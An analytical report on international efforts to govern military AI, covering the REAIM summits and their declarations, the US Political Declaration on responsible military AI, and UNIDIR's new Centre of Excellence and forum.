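The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. Each summit has produced a non-binding document. The figures below come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* and Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

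| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 on Spain's later list | No | No |

REAIM (2024) called for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Just Security reports that this wording was China's main objection. The 2026 document leaves the subject out. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. But Britain, France and the United States had already accepted nearly the same wording in 2022. Dropping it did not regain China's support, if that was the organisers' aim.

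Of the 85 states at A Coruña, 35 endorsed the document there. Spain lists 45 endorsers, including three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) and 24 of NATO's 32 members, but not Poland or the three Baltic states. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggest that states unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign texts it might oppose. That would fit these four, which rely on American protection against Russia. However, Bruun and colleagues list all four among the co-sponsors of the UN's 2025 resolution on military AI, which the United States voted against, so fear of displeasing Washington can't be the whole explanation.

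The Pathways document (REAIM, 2026) is more practical than its predecessors. It asks armed forces to keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and train staff before they use a system. It also invites states to share their methods for legal reviews, hold joint exercises, visit each other's research centres and consider crisis-communication arrangements. These measures are voluntary, and phrases such as "where consistent with national security" let a state withhold whatever it chooses. The incident reporting seems to be for each country's own use, since the document does not ask states to notify one another.

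The summits have mainly changed diplomacy. They led to regional consultations, an expert commission and the two UN resolutions that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. There is little public evidence that any armed force has altered a weapon or a warning system because of the summits. RSIS found that the 2026 document adopted only two of the commission's five core recommendations. It left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. The summit ended with no successor announced.

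### The American declaration

The United States launched its own initiative, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, on the last day of the first summit in February 2023 (Perry World House, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026). The final text sets out ten measures. It calls on states to train users to avoid automation bias, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, among other things. An early version also called for human control of nuclear weapons, which the final text doesn't mention. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023).

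The endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" on how they were carrying out the measures. The text sets no deadline and names no body to receive or check the information. The declaration led to some practical work, including a plenary meeting, working groups, and help for states with less experience of military AI. Just Security reports that this process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025. The states' public commitment remains, but the meetings at which they could question one another have ended. Horowitz and Kahn want the REAIM summits to take over the training and advice, with middle powers in the lead.

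The Incidents at Sea agreement lasted longer, partly because both navies had a reason to keep holding its annual meetings, whereas the declaration's process depended heavily on one government. The U.S. Navy reported that Washington and Moscow resumed the meetings after missing 2020 because of the pandemic.

### UNIDIR's centre and forum

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) promised research on AI agents and the spread of military AI, guidance for national defence strategies, and a shared glossary of terms. Lopez Conte's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) provided the promised guidance in October. The guidelines may help governments that have no policy yet, but their publication does not show that any government has followed them.

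UNIDIR planned to launch a forum within the centre on 22 October 2026, for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Two days earlier, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was "vague on exactly what the initiative will do", according to ABC News. On the centre's web page, UNIDIR now invites people to join the forum to exchange views and build connections. It also announced a project on the misuse of AI by armed groups, and in November it advertised an event to review the centre's first six months.

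The forum has no power to negotiate rules or inspect anyone's forces, but it could do preparatory work for some of the simpler agreements. For example, American, Russian and Chinese officers could use it to compare signals for uncrewed boats or agree on what a first report of an AI incident should contain. It is still unclear whether governments will send officers who know enough to do this and let them speak freely.
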